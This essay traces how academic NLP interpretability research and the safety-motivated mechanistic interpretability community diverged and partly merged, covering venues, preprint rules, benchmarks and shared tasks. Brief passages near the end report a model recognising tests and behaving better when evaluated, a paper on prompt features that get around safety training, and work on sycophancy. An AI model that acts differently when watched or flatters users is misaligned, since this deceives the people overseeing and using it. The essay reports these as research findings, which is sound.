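Of the possible harms, lost credit has the best evidence. Besides the omission of Arora and colleagues, the main examples are that Nanda misattributed activation patching and that the first Othello-GPT paper didn't cite Giulianelli and colleagues. Nanda and Anthropic both gave fuller credit within about a year. But a correction in a later paper doesn't reach everyone who learned the subject from the earlier one, and citations affect who gets jobs and grants.

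The evidence for repeated errors is more mixed. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the newer community reopened old debates, such as whether correlational evidence is enough and how powerful a probe should be. They point out that sparse autoencoders have many of the same weaknesses as probes, and that calls to check autoencoder features with interventions resemble what NLP researchers did with probes from 2018 onwards.

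Casper described a mistake of this kind before circuits researchers widely recognised it. Some researchers looked for circuits by removing every part of a network that a task didn't seem to need. Casper objected that this was a form of network compression, and that a 2020 study had produced networks that performed well just by pruning networks with random weights. A pruned network that can do a task is therefore poor evidence that the full network does it the same way. Two years later, Méloux and colleagues listed searches that had found plausible circuits in random networks.

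But unfamiliarity with NLP research can't explain all such errors. Academics who had read the probing literature also kept using weak baselines, which is partly why Méloux and colleagues thought a standard test was necessary. Reading earlier work clearly helped in at least one case, when Anthropic's 2021 team adjusted its attention weights to avoid a known way of misreading them.

Wasted effort is the hardest harm to demonstrate, because we would need to know what researchers would have done if they had read more. Softmax linear units are a possible example. Anthropic later concluded that they might make some neurons easier to interpret but others harder, and noted that another group had found a similar effect in a somewhat different setting. But nobody had shown that this would happen in a transformer, and the failure helped persuade Anthropic to try sparse autoencoders instead.

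The work on sparse features may be another case where overlooking earlier research mattered. In 2021 Yun and colleagues applied sparse coding to BERT, a relatively small model. A year later, Elhage and colleagues described applying it to a real network as a "major engineering challenge". Knowing about the earlier study might have given them a head start, but they would still have had to find perhaps a thousand times more directions than a large model has neurons, using billions of tokens. Saphra and Wiegreffe believe that the divide between the communities leads to duplicated research, but they do not estimate how much.

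## Why did the two communities publish in different places?

The NLP analysis community had an annual workshop from 2018 and its own track at the main NLP conferences from 2020. Until mid-2023, the safety-motivated community published most of its work on websites and forums, and when it turned to academic venues, it preferred general machine learning conferences to ACL conferences.

### A workshop and a conference track

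NLP researchers who analysed neural networks had often struggled to find an audience, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe. In 2018 Tal Linzen, Grzegorz Chrupała and Afra Alishahi organised the first workshop for them, BlackboxNLP, at EMNLP, one of the two leading NLP conferences. They received 76 submissions, more than they had expected. Alishahi and colleagues later reported 75 submissions and more than 600 people signed up to attend.

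The workshop brought together people who used different names for the same method. Alishahi and colleagues list four terms for probing: "auxiliary task", "diagnostic classifier", "probing" and "decoding". Giulianelli and colleagues, who had used a probe to correct an LSTM's errors, won the best paper award.

Authors could also present short work at BlackboxNLP as extended abstracts. Zhang and Bowman's comparison of trained and random networks and the GLUE tests of language understanding both appeared there as three-page abstracts. Clark and colleagues presented their study of BERT's attention at the workshop in 2019, and Geiger and colleagues presented interchange interventions in 2020. By 2023, the programme included a talk on Othello-GPT by Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg.

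These are the available figures for each year:

| Year | Submissions | Full papers | Extended abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 76 | 33 | 23 |
| 2019 | – | 29 | 16 |
| 2020 | – | 31 | 9 |
| 2021 | – | 43 | – |
| 2022 | – | 37 | – |
| 2023 | 66 | 29 | 17 |
| 2024 | – | 35 | – |
| 2025 | 99 | 28 | 26 |

The figures for 2021, 2022 and 2024 cover everything in the proceedings except the front matter, as listed on the *BlackboxNLP* page of the ACL Anthology, the association's online archive. They may therefore include shared-task papers. In 2025, BlackboxNLP accepted three of these in addition to 28 full papers. The 2019 proceedings contain 28 papers, one fewer than the organisers said they had accepted.

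The workshop became more selective as submissions grew. It accepted about 74% of submissions in 2018, 70% in 2023 and 58% in 2025, counting abstracts and shared-task papers. It published no more full papers in 2025 than in 2019, so most of the field's growth was in work published elsewhere.

Much of that growth was in the conference track. A track is a subject area that authors choose when they submit a paper to a conference. The ACL's annual conference and EMNLP have both had a track for interpretability and analysis since 2020. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) counted 90 papers in this track at the two conferences in 2020 and 160 in 2023. This 77.8% increase was the largest for any track that had existed since 2020. By 2023 the track had more than five times as many papers as BlackboxNLP.

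The organisers of ACL (2026) also chose explainability as the conference's special theme. The main conference accepted 29 of the theme track's 124 submissions (23%), and another 27 (22%) went into Findings, a companion publication. Across all 12,148 conference submissions, the rates were 18.9% and 17.8%. Besides the study of models' internals, the theme covered how to judge whether an explanation is faithful and whether people find it reasonable.

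### Did other NLP researchers use this work?

A track can grow without anyone outside it using the results. Critics complained that interpretability research had little effect on how people build models, and Mosbach and colleagues tested this with a citation study and a survey.

They began with all the papers from the two conferences between 2018 and 2023, including 477 on interpretability and analysis. They defined this subject broadly, as any work meant to give a deeper understanding of the behaviour or inner workings of NLP models, so it included studies that only examined outputs. They then added every paper that these papers cited or that cited them, for a total of 185,384.

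Most of the added papers had no track, so a classifier assigned one from the title and abstract. It was unreliable at telling all the tracks apart, with an F1 score of 0.61. In two tests meant to check how well it recognised interpretability papers, it was right 78.1% and 87.8% of the time.

A few famous papers can dominate a track's citation count, so Mosbach and colleagues compared tracks using the citation success index:

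index = probability that a random paper from track A has more citations than a random paper from track B

An interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of beating a machine translation paper from the same year, where 50% means that neither track has an advantage. Only the tracks on ethics and on large language models did better than interpretability that year.

Most citations of interpretability papers came from outside the track, but this was not unusual among tracks. Mosbach and colleagues also measured how often a paper lay on the shortest chain of citations between two others. By this measure, the typical interpretability paper was more central than the typical paper in any other track except large language models.

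The survey had 138 respondents between March and June 2024, and 61% of them did not work on interpretability. Among those who didn't, 60% said interpretability research gave them ideas for their own work, and 65% said it had changed how they thought about what models can and can't do. Among those who did, the figures were 91% and 77%. Only nine respondents said the research did not affect their work at all.

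Most respondents to Mosbach and colleagues' survey thought that progress in NLP from 2019 to 2024 would have been slower without interpretability research, but not impossible. Those who worked on the subject, or read a lot about it, rated its effect on progress lower than others did. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that people in this group may know the field better, but also that outsiders may read only its best papers.

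The researchers then found 456 papers from outside the field that drew heavily on at least one of the ten most cited interpretability papers. Over a third of these proposed new methods, such as ways to reduce bias. But 28 of the 50 most cited papers outside the field did not draw heavily on any interpretability research. The complaint is therefore wrong about NLP research in general but more accurate about its most prominent models, datasets and methods.

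When asked what was missing, 25% of those who answered mentioned a unified understanding of the big picture. One respondent wanted researchers to climb "the right hill" instead of studying interesting individual behaviours. The next most common concerns were that the research had few practical uses, did not improve models, and gave no guidance on what to do differently. Some wanted more collaboration with experts in other subjects and more studies of users. Another 10% said that the field had not agreed on which methods to trust.

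Mosbach and colleagues recommend that researchers look for general truths about models, aim for results others can act on, involve people in their evaluations, and agree on rigorous methods, preferably causal ones. Several respondents, including one who wrote "It's cool! That's enough for me," objected to judging the research by its usefulness at all.

The respondents were not a random sample. PhD students made up 41.3% of them, and only five were full professors. The initial set of papers also left out BlackboxNLP, the general machine learning conferences, LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and Anthropic's website. Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed influential work there, and some respondents named forum and blog posts as influences. The citation results therefore apply mainly to the NLP analysis community.

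### Websites, forums and chat servers

The Circuits thread ran from March 2020 to April 2021 on Distill, an online machine learning journal known for its interactive figures. Distill stopped taking new work in 2021. After Olah and several colleagues moved to Anthropic, they published on their own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread. Other researchers wrote for LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, or for the Alignment Forum, a related site for research on AI safety.

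According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, researchers also shared results on the chat services Discord and Slack and at invitation-only workshops, including one at MIT in 2023. They rarely published in academic venues or on arXiv, the server where most machine learning researchers post their papers.

Web articles suited this kind of research in some ways. A reader can move the cursor over a word and see where each attention head attends, whereas a printed paper has room for only a few such patterns. Web articles can also be longer. An accepted full paper at BlackboxNLP can have nine pages, plus references and an optional page on ethics and limitations, which would not have been enough for the long derivations and appendices in Anthropic's 2021 article.

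Authors could also publish partial results without persuading a reviewer that these were sufficient. Elhage and colleagues described their inability to explain feed-forward layers as a major weakness, and Olsson and colleagues published largely correlational evidence about induction heads in large models. A conference reviewer might reasonably have asked either group for more experiments. But the ACL route also had some room for unfinished work. BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2026) invites two-page abstracts on work in progress, which don't have to be anonymous. The proceedings do not include them, so authors can still publish a full paper elsewhere.

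Few of these results reached arXiv, even though it has no peer review and no page limit. Researchers would have had to rewrite a web article as a conventional paper and lose its interactive figures. They may not have thought this worth the trouble, since the readers they most wanted were already on the forums. Career incentives probably mattered too. A PhD student in NLP needs published papers to get an academic job, but an employee of an AI company or an independent researcher with a grant may not.

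The separation could then continue through a misunderstanding. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that the newer community may have assumed that NLP researchers were absent from the forums because they were not interested, when many of them did not know the discussions existed.

### Should researchers withhold results?

Some members of the safety-motivated community argued against publishing interpretability research at all, because understanding why a model works may also help people build a more capable one. If companies can use a result to improve their models faster than safety researchers can use it to make models safer, publishing it could do more harm than good.

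Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan discussed this argument in a 2023 forum post and concluded that no single rule would suit every result. They recommended publishing low-risk work widely, but showing work to a few trusted people first if it had a high potential to advance capabilities. Others wanted the community to engage more with academia.

In the survey by Mosbach and colleagues, half of the respondents gave improving models' capabilities as a reason why interpretability research matters. But of the five subfields in the survey, they considered it least important for the engineering of large language models, where 31% said it was not important. Together with the citation results, this suggests that published interpretability research had seldom driven major advances, which should reassure anyone who worries that publishing it speeds up AI.

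However, this is weak reassurance, because companies can use a result without citing it, and one unusually useful finding could matter more than hundreds of ordinary ones. Xiao and colleagues' work on attention sinks led directly to a more efficient way of processing long texts, which shows how closely understanding and capability can be linked.

Withholding results also hinders safety research, because outsiders can't check or build on them. And the argument explains only some of the community's habits. Anyone can read LessWrong, so a researcher who feared that a result was dangerous would have had little reason to post it there. That fear better explains private chats, closed workshops and results that never appeared.

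### The ACL's limits on preprints

A preprint is a version of a paper that its authors put online before a journal or conference has accepted it. Before 2024, the ACL did not allow authors to post a preprint with their names on it between one month before the submission deadline and the decision on the paper.

The ACL restricted preprints to keep reviewing anonymous, since a reviewer who has seen a preprint may know who wrote the paper and may favour a famous laboratory over an unknown student. Authors could still post a preprint before the anonymity period began, but this only helped those who finished early. Someone who completed the experiments two weeks before the deadline had to choose between submitting to the ACL and sharing the work immediately.

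That choice was especially unattractive to people used to discussing results as soon as they had them. Other machine learning conferences also reviewed papers anonymously but let authors post preprints at any time. Saphra and Wiegreffe say the ACL's policy helped discourage mechanistic interpretability researchers, who had begun submitting to general machine learning conferences but mostly not to specialised NLP venues. Neel Nanda conceded that this gap existed.

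In 2023, Yonatan Belinkov publicly invited mechanistic interpretability researchers to submit to the ACL's conferences and BlackboxNLP. He argued that meeting at the same conferences would help the field grow even if people disagreed about methods.

The ACL dropped its restrictions on preprints in January 2024, and BlackboxNLP now lets authors submit a paper no matter when they posted the preprint. The call for the 2026 workshop still requires full papers to be anonymous, but a reviewer may already have read a version online with the authors' names on it. The ACL has therefore accepted less reliable anonymity so that researchers can share their work sooner.

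Submissions to BlackboxNLP rose by half between 2023 and 2025. The new policy may have contributed, but interest in language models was growing quickly anyway. The old policy also can't explain why the safety-motivated community used forums, because its members could have submitted to machine learning conferences without giving up early preprints. The old policy better explains why they avoided the ACL once they started writing conference papers.

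### Who checks the results?

In peer review, other researchers assess a conference paper before the organisers decide whether to accept it. ACL (2024) took place in the first year that all of the association's conferences relied entirely on ACL Rolling Review. Authors submit a paper to a shared pool of reviewers, then use the reviews to apply to a particular conference.

The reviewing system is under strain. In the January 2026 round, 8,594 reviewers handled 10,518 submissions, which is between three and four reviews each if every paper needs three. The organisers of ACL 2026 reported delays at several stages and had to find emergency reviewers. In LINGUIST List's *2026 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (Hungary)*, EMNLP's organisers refer to a policy on "highly irresponsible reviewers" and announce an experiment in which authors can request an additional AI review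 that doesn't affect the decision.

Reviewers also miss errors. Some submissions to ACL 2026 cited works that do not exist, and reviewers caught many of them. But the organisers then checked the final versions of the accepted papers, using software to flag suspicious references and people to confirm them, and found over 100 more papers with false references, which they rejected. A false reference doesn't prove that a paper's results are wrong, but it is easier to detect than a badly designed experiment.

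Reviewers also cannot enforce standards that a field does not have. Tenney and colleagues published their study of BERT's layers before control tasks existed, so no reviewer could have asked for one. Some respondents told Mosbach and colleagues that the field lacked trustworthy methods, which was a problem for reviewers too.

Work on forums and websites is criticised after publication, by whoever chooses to comment or repeat the experiment. This criticism can be thorough. Anthropic's 2021 account of induction heads had no conventional peer review, but Olah later corrected it in public, and Adam Scherlis tested it in similar models, whereas a typical peer reviewer doesn't rerun experiments. Comments are also public, so readers could follow Casper's dispute with the people who thought he had exaggerated. Readers of an ACL paper usually see neither the reviewers' objections nor the authors'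 replies.

But nobody has to check a forum post, and the people who do may have the same gaps in their knowledge as its author. Nanda's guide credited activation patching to the wrong paper. An NLP reviewer might well have noticed the mistake, but few of the newcomers who read the guide knew enough to catch it.

Academics can also criticise a published paper by writing another one. Wiegreffe and Pinter answered Jain and Wallace's paper on attention within six months, and their new experiments probably took the dispute further than comments would have. But few papers receive such a detailed reply.

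### How much time does a forum post save?

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg's study of Othello-GPT appeared in both places. Nanda posted the main finding on an online forum in March 2023, and the reviewed paper was presented as a talk at the BlackboxNLP workshop that December. Forum readers therefore had the result more than eight months before the workshop.

Some of that delay comes from writing the paper, and the rest depends on the venue. Workshops are faster than the main conferences. BlackboxNLP's *Last Call for Papers* (2024) gave a submission deadline of 15 August and a decision date of 20 September, 36 days later. The schedule for BlackboxNLP (2026) allowed 53 days. By contrast, most papers put forward for ACL 2026 had entered review in January, for a conference in July.

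Preprints remove most of this difference because authors can share them before review begins. The first paper by Geva and colleagues on feed-forward layers was online in December 2020, almost a year before its conference publication. Posting on a forum still saves the time it takes to write a full paper, but in 2024 the ACL's rules stopped being a reason to wait.

### Credit and access

Where researchers publish can affect who gets credit, as it probably did when NLP researchers overlooked the LessWrong post on the logit lens. A pseudonymous forum post is also hard to use in a job application, even if many people adopt the idea.

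A published paper has named authors, a stable reference and a place in the databases that count citations. But those databases can underestimate influence. In discussing influential interpretability research, Mosbach and colleagues trace the idea that components read from and write to a "residual stream" to Anthropic's 2021 article. Their starting papers did not include articles from the website where it appeared.

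The ACL Anthology, the forums and Anthropic's website are all free to read. Taking part in a forum discussion is also free and doesn't require a university post, which helps to explain how people with no background in machine learning could enter the field. Attending a conference is more expensive, and some participants need a visa, although ACL 2026 included over 1,000 online presentations.

Parts of the forum route were private. A researcher had to know that a Slack or Discord group existed before joining it, and needed an invitation to attend the 2023 workshop at MIT. Even members of a group might struggle to find a result from months earlier, because search engines do not normally index these chats. BlackboxNLP now has a Discord server too, but it advertises the server on its public website and still publishes its full papers in the Anthology.

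## Have the two communities merged?

The two communities were already using many of the same methods by 2023, often without knowing it, so shared methods alone are weak evidence of a merger. It would be stronger evidence if their members met, wrote papers together, tested their methods on the same tasks and wanted the same things from the results.

### Panels and workshops

BlackboxNLP held a panel on mechanistic interpretability in December 2023, and researchers in New England have since organised regional meetings on the subject. The first mechanistic interpretability workshop at a major machine learning conference took place at ICML in Vienna in July 2024. Its announcement, *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (2024), presented the workshop as a sign that the subject was "gaining legitimacy as an academic field".

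The seven organisers came from both communities. Mor Geva had worked on feed-forward layers as memories and Atticus Geiger on interchange interventions, while Neel Nanda and Lawrence Chan came from the safety-motivated community. Naomi Saphra was on the panel, and Chris Olah gave a talk remotely. The organisers accepted 93 papers, according to the website of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024). They acknowledged that industry and academia still worked in "relatively separate threads", each with its own terminology. But their list of work on activation patching started with Vig and colleagues' 2020 study, which was missing from Nanda's guide two years earlier.

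Lee and Arcuschin Moreno write in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, their proposal for a third workshop, that the second attracted over 600 people at NeurIPS in December 2025. About as many signed up for the first BlackboxNLP in 2018. The second workshop's call for papers (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2025) invited any work that helps people understand networks through their internal states, which would have covered most of BERTology. NeurIPS lists Sarah Wiegreffe, co-author of the history of the two communities, among the organisers.

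The organisers planned the third workshop, at ICML in Seoul in July 2026, around the debate between pragmatic and ambitious interpretability. The committee was smaller, with six members, and did not include Geva, Geiger or Wiegreffe (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2026).

Some NLP researchers have also set up their own workshops. Ellie Pavlick, who co-wrote the 2019 study of BERT's pipeline, helped organise CogInterp, a workshop at NeurIPS 2025 on the cognitive processes of neural networks. The organisers placed their subject between behavioural tests and mechanistic interpretability. They thought AI researchers had been slow to adopt methods from cognitive science partly because the communities were separate.

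### Joint surveys

The 2025 survey of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues had co-authors from both communities, including Geiger, Geva and Stephen Casper, who had accused the safety-motivated community of reinventing older research. The survey describes two ways to study a network. Researchers can split the network into parts, describe what each part does and test the descriptions, or they can start with a concept and look for the components that represent it, for example with a probe. The first approach resembles the early circuits work and the second most of BERTology, but the survey treats both as mechanistic interpretability.

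The 2026 survey by Mueller and colleagues has 13 authors, of whom only Samuel Marks was at Anthropic. Afra Alishahi, a founder of BlackboxNLP, was the editor who handled it for *Computational Linguistics*. The survey groups studies by the part of the network they examine, whichever community they came from, so Anthropic's sparse autoencoders appear alongside Shauli Ravfogel's work on removing information from BERT. Both look for directions that don't correspond to single neurons.

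Barez and colleagues, who also come from both communities, wrote in 2026 that scattered research communities had "increasingly converged" under the term mechanistic interpretability. But the two 2026 surveys date the start of the modern field differently. Mueller and colleagues find the first signs of the current wave in 2017 and 2018, and name the study in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to correct an LSTM. Barez and colleagues also discuss the early probing studies, but credit Olah's work on vision networks with laying the foundation of modern mechanistic interpretability.

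### A common test

Researchers used to evaluate new methods on tasks and measures they chose themselves, which made the results hard to compare. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) to address this. It has two tracks, one for finding circuits and one for finding the variables of a proposed algorithm. The tasks include the indirect object task ("When John and Mary went to the store…"), arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. The models range from the small GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

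In the circuit track, a method ranks the connections between a model's components by importance. The evaluators keep the top-ranked connections and patch everything else with activations from a changed prompt. They then measure how much of the model's preference for the correct answer survives:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing kept)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing kept))

Here m is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the answer to the changed prompt. Suppose m is 4 for the full model and −4 when everything is patched. A circuit with m = 2 then has a faithfulness of 6/8, or 0.75, and one with m = 6 has 10/8, or 1.25.

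A circuit can score above 1 if it leaves out components that favour the wrong answer, such as the heads in GPT-2 that push towards "John". Whether this is good depends on the purpose, so the benchmark reports two numbers. Both use faithfulness at a range of circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections upwards:

performance ratio = area under the faithfulness curve

distance from the model = area between the faithfulness curve and 1

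A high performance ratio means the method finds components that help the model do the task. A distance near zero means the circuits it finds reproduce the full model's behavior, including its mistakes.

The best method on average drew on work from both communities. Vig and colleagues had measured indirect effects by patching, and Nanda's attribution patching approximated those effects with gradients. In 2024 Michael Hanna and colleagues improved the approximation by calculating the gradient at several points between the two prompts instead of at one. The approximation sometimes beat exact patching, perhaps because exact patching was so slow that the researchers had to use fewer examples.

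The second track uses interchange interventions. For example, a model might add 17 and 25 by storing a carried 1. If a researcher replaces that stored value with the value from 30 + 47, which has no carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

Geiger's method, which searches for directions that match a variable, generally did best in this track. In one task, researchers tried to find where Google's Gemma 2 stored the position of the correct answer to multiple-choice school science questions. Averaged over layers, Geiger's method scored 76%, single neurons 63% and sparse autoencoder features 54%. But for the carried digit in Gemma, all three scored between 31% and 33%.

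These results are evidence against using sparse autoencoders to locate a known variable, but not against using them to discover unexpected concepts. Geiger's method also has an advantage on this benchmark because it trains its directions on the benchmark's measure.

### What the 2025 shared task found

BlackboxNLP based its 2025 shared task on the benchmark. In a shared task, several teams work on the same problem and the organisers compare their results. Four teams entered ten methods (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*).

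Three teams worked on circuits. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined existing methods, and their best entry averaged the scores from four methods. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues recalculated each connection's score on different samples of the data and removed connections that helped in some samples but hurt in others. They also controlled the mix of helpful and harmful connections in the circuit.

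In this table, each cell gives the distance from the model (lower is better), followed by the performance ratio (higher is better):

| Method | GPT-2, indirect object | Qwen 2.5, indirect object | Qwen 2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 0.02 / 2.30 | 0.49 / 1.21 | 0.36 / 0.85 |
| Improved attribution patching | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.08 / 1.16 |
| Average of four methods | 0.03 / 2.43 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.04 / 1.19 |
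| Removing unstable connections | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.01 / 1.71 | 0.08 / 1.04 |

Random circuits had distances of 0.72 to 0.75, so the existing methods left little room to improve on that measure. Averaging improved the performance ratio more than the distance. Neither approach was best in every case, and Nikankin's did much worse than improved attribution patching on multiple-choice questions with Llama (a distance of 0.45 against 0.14).

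The third team scored whole paths through the network instead of single connections. This worked well for GPT-2, with a distance of 0.02, but poorly for Qwen, with a distance of 0.57 on the same task. The fourth team, on the variable track, improved on earlier results by allowing non-linear transformations of the activations.

The shared task made results easier to compare, but it is modest evidence of a merger. Only four teams entered, and two of the organisers, Dana Arad and Yonatan Belinkov, were also co-authors of Nikankin's entry. The benchmark paper's 23 authors came mostly from universities, and none listed Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind as an affiliation. But three of them, Geiger, Wiegreffe and Iván Arcuschin, have helped organise the mechanistic interpretability workshops.

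### Shared software and repeated experiments

Anthropic's researchers were more directly involved in Circuit-Tracer, a software library that BlackboxNLP selected for one of its few talks in 2025. Two of the library's four authors, Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen, were at Anthropic. The first author, Michael Hanna, had published at BlackboxNLP in 2021.

Circuit-Tracer makes it easier to apply a method that Anthropic had published earlier that year:

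1. Replace the model's feed-forward layers with transcoders, which are networks trained to reproduce a layer's output using a few active features.
2. Run a prompt and calculate how strongly each active feature affects later features and the predicted token.
3. Remove the weak connections and draw the rest as a graph.
4. Test the graph by changing features and checking whether the output changes as expected.

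An academic with a small open model can therefore use a method designed at an AI company. The last step matters because the transcoders don't reproduce the layers perfectly, so the graph may leave out part of what the model does.

Casper also co-wrote a 2025 workshop paper about which features of a prompt get around a model's safety training. Three of the workshop's 26 extended abstracts were about sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and another was about finding linguistic signs of misalignment. These subjects come from AI safety and were rare at the BERT-era workshops.

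For 2026, BlackboxNLP added a reproducibility challenge, which invited researchers to repeat published work with stronger baselines, other models or better measures, and welcomed negative results. Two of the seven works on its reading list are LessWrong posts. In one, Wes Gurnee reports that replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction disturbs the model more than a random error of the same size. The list also includes the papers on dead salmons and on the interpretability illusion in BERT.

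In 2023, NLP researchers complained that forum authors ignored their papers. By 2026, the call for papers from BlackboxNLP (2026), an ACL workshop, recommended forum posts alongside conference papers. It also offered a track for six-page papers on reproducibility, which the organisers described as useful but usually hard to publish.

### The return of simple methods

In late 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up trying to reverse engineer whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) recommend choosing a problem that matters for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), then finding a proxy task that measures progress on it.

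They also recommend "method minimalism", in which researchers first try prompting the model, reading its written reasoning, training a probe or adding a steering vector, and develop a more complicated method only if these fail.

Their main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, partly because the model had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. They did not need a full account of how the model recognises a test to do this.

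The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, mostly measuring how accurately and sparsely the autoencoders reconstructed activations. Nanda and colleagues now say these measures were poor evidence of whether the autoencoders were useful. They had expected a probe that used sparse features to work better than an ordinary one on unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not. They still consider sparse autoencoders useful for discovering unexpected concepts.

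All this brings the safety-motivated community closer to academic NLP, where probes had been a standard method since 2016. Academics were also asking for more practical results. In their 2024 survey, Mosbach and colleagues urged interpretability researchers to aim for findings that others could act on. The Actionable Interpretability workshop at ICML 2025 invited comparisons between interpretability methods and alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning.

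But the two groups want to solve different problems. The ICML workshop listed false statements by models, bias, and uses in healthcare and finance. The DeepMind team writes, "Our priority is to help AGI go well." It also says its approach is broader than mechanistic interpretability, and that it doesn't much care what people call the team.

Some readers objected. One argued that a focus on impact leads researchers away from important discoveries, which often come from curiosity, and that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work. Some of the academics who answered Mosbach and colleagues had also resisted judging research by its usefulness. The disagreement over curiosity and usefulness is therefore not simply between the two communities.

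### What still separates them

NeurIPS lists 12 organisers for its 2025 mechanistic interpretability workshop. None of them appears in the BlackboxNLP 2025 proceedings as an organiser, reviewer or author of a published paper. This is a rough comparison, because 12 organisers are a small sample and the proceedings don't list who wrote the extended abstracts. Three of the 12 (Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg) had published the Othello-GPT study at BlackboxNLP in 2023. A better test would count how many people had papers accepted at both workshops.

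The two communities also still prefer different venues. All three mechanistic interpretability workshops took place at general machine learning conferences, and Sharkey and colleagues published their survey in a machine learning journal. The DeepMind team announced its new approach on the Alignment Forum. These preferences matter less than they did, because authors don't have to choose a single venue. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop accepts papers that are under review elsewhere (*Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, 2026), and BlackboxNLP does the same for abstracts.

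Linguistics remains important in BlackboxNLP's stated aims. The 2026 call asks for work on the linguistic properties that models capture, and names linguistics among the sciences it draws on. The long list of topics for the 2024 ICML workshop includes vision, protein folding and neuroscience, but not linguistics. In practice the difference is smaller, since only a few papers at BlackboxNLP 2025 studied a particular linguistic phenomenon.

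Funding also differs, although nobody seems to have compared it systematically. Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge a European Research Council grant called DIALECT and another from the German Research Foundation. Charities connected with effective altruism have paid for much of the safety-motivated research, and AI companies employ many of its best-known researchers. The committee of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) included people from the training programme MATS and from two AI safety organisations, METR and FAR.AI. Different funders don't necessarily lead to different research, because a grant for research on language can also pay for a study of circuits.

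The clearest remaining difference is how much importance each community gives to catastrophic risk. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people work on pragmatic interpretability, which it defines by its purpose of solving safety problems on the way to AGI. The main tools are probes and steering vectors, which an NLP researcher might also use to study grammar or reduce bias. The 2026 BlackboxNLP call for papers covers steering and failures of language models but doesn't mention AGI or catastrophic risk.

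Motives also vary within each community. Barez and colleagues open their survey with the dangers of increasingly capable AI. Yanai Elazar, who led the work on amnesic probing, is a co-author, as are Geva and Saphra, and all three had published in NLP long before the survey.

### One field or one label?

The case for a single field is that researchers can now build on each other's work without joining the other community. A student could start with Nanda's approximation, correct it as Hanna did, test it on a benchmark built mostly by academics and present the result at either workshop. Each group also has reason to care when the other's work shows it is wrong, as when sparse autoencoders did no better than neurons on that benchmark.

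The argument that one label covers two groups is that their members would act differently if interpretability stopped being useful for safety. The DeepMind team has said that its researchers should work on whatever helps most, even if it isn't interpretability. A linguist who wants to know how a model learns agreement would have no reason to stop. Someone who studies a model for its own sake may also continue a slow, detailed analysis that a safety researcher would abandon for a simple probe.

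On present evidence, the first view is more accurate about methods and the second about goals. Joint authorship and common tests make it hard to argue that the communities are still separate, but the overlap is concentrated in fairly few people, such as Geiger, Geva, Hanna and Wiegreffe. The pragmatic approach could also reverse part of the convergence. When academics adopted the name "mechanistic interpretability", one of the best-known safety teams was deciding that its future work might not fit it.
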